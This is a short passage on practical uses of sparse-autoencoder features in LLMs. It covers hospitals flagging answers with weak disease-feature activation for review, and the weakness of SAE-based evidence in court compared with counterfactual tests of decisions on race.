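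Clinicians have little use for features during a consultation, because they need evidence about the patient, but features might help a hospital choose which answers to review. When clinicians in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* compared answers without knowing how the researchers had produced them, they preferred the one with stronger activation of the relevant disease features in 76% of the pairs where activation differed most. A hospital could try sending answers with weak activation for extra review, after checking that this catches more errors than reviewing a random sample of the same size.

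In court, an expert could use ablation or a circuit to support a claim that a model relied on race. The other side could train a different SAE, find different features and argue that the original ones were an artifact of the method. A test that compares the model's decisions on applications that differ only in race would be harder to dispute, and a judge could understand it without learning about activations.
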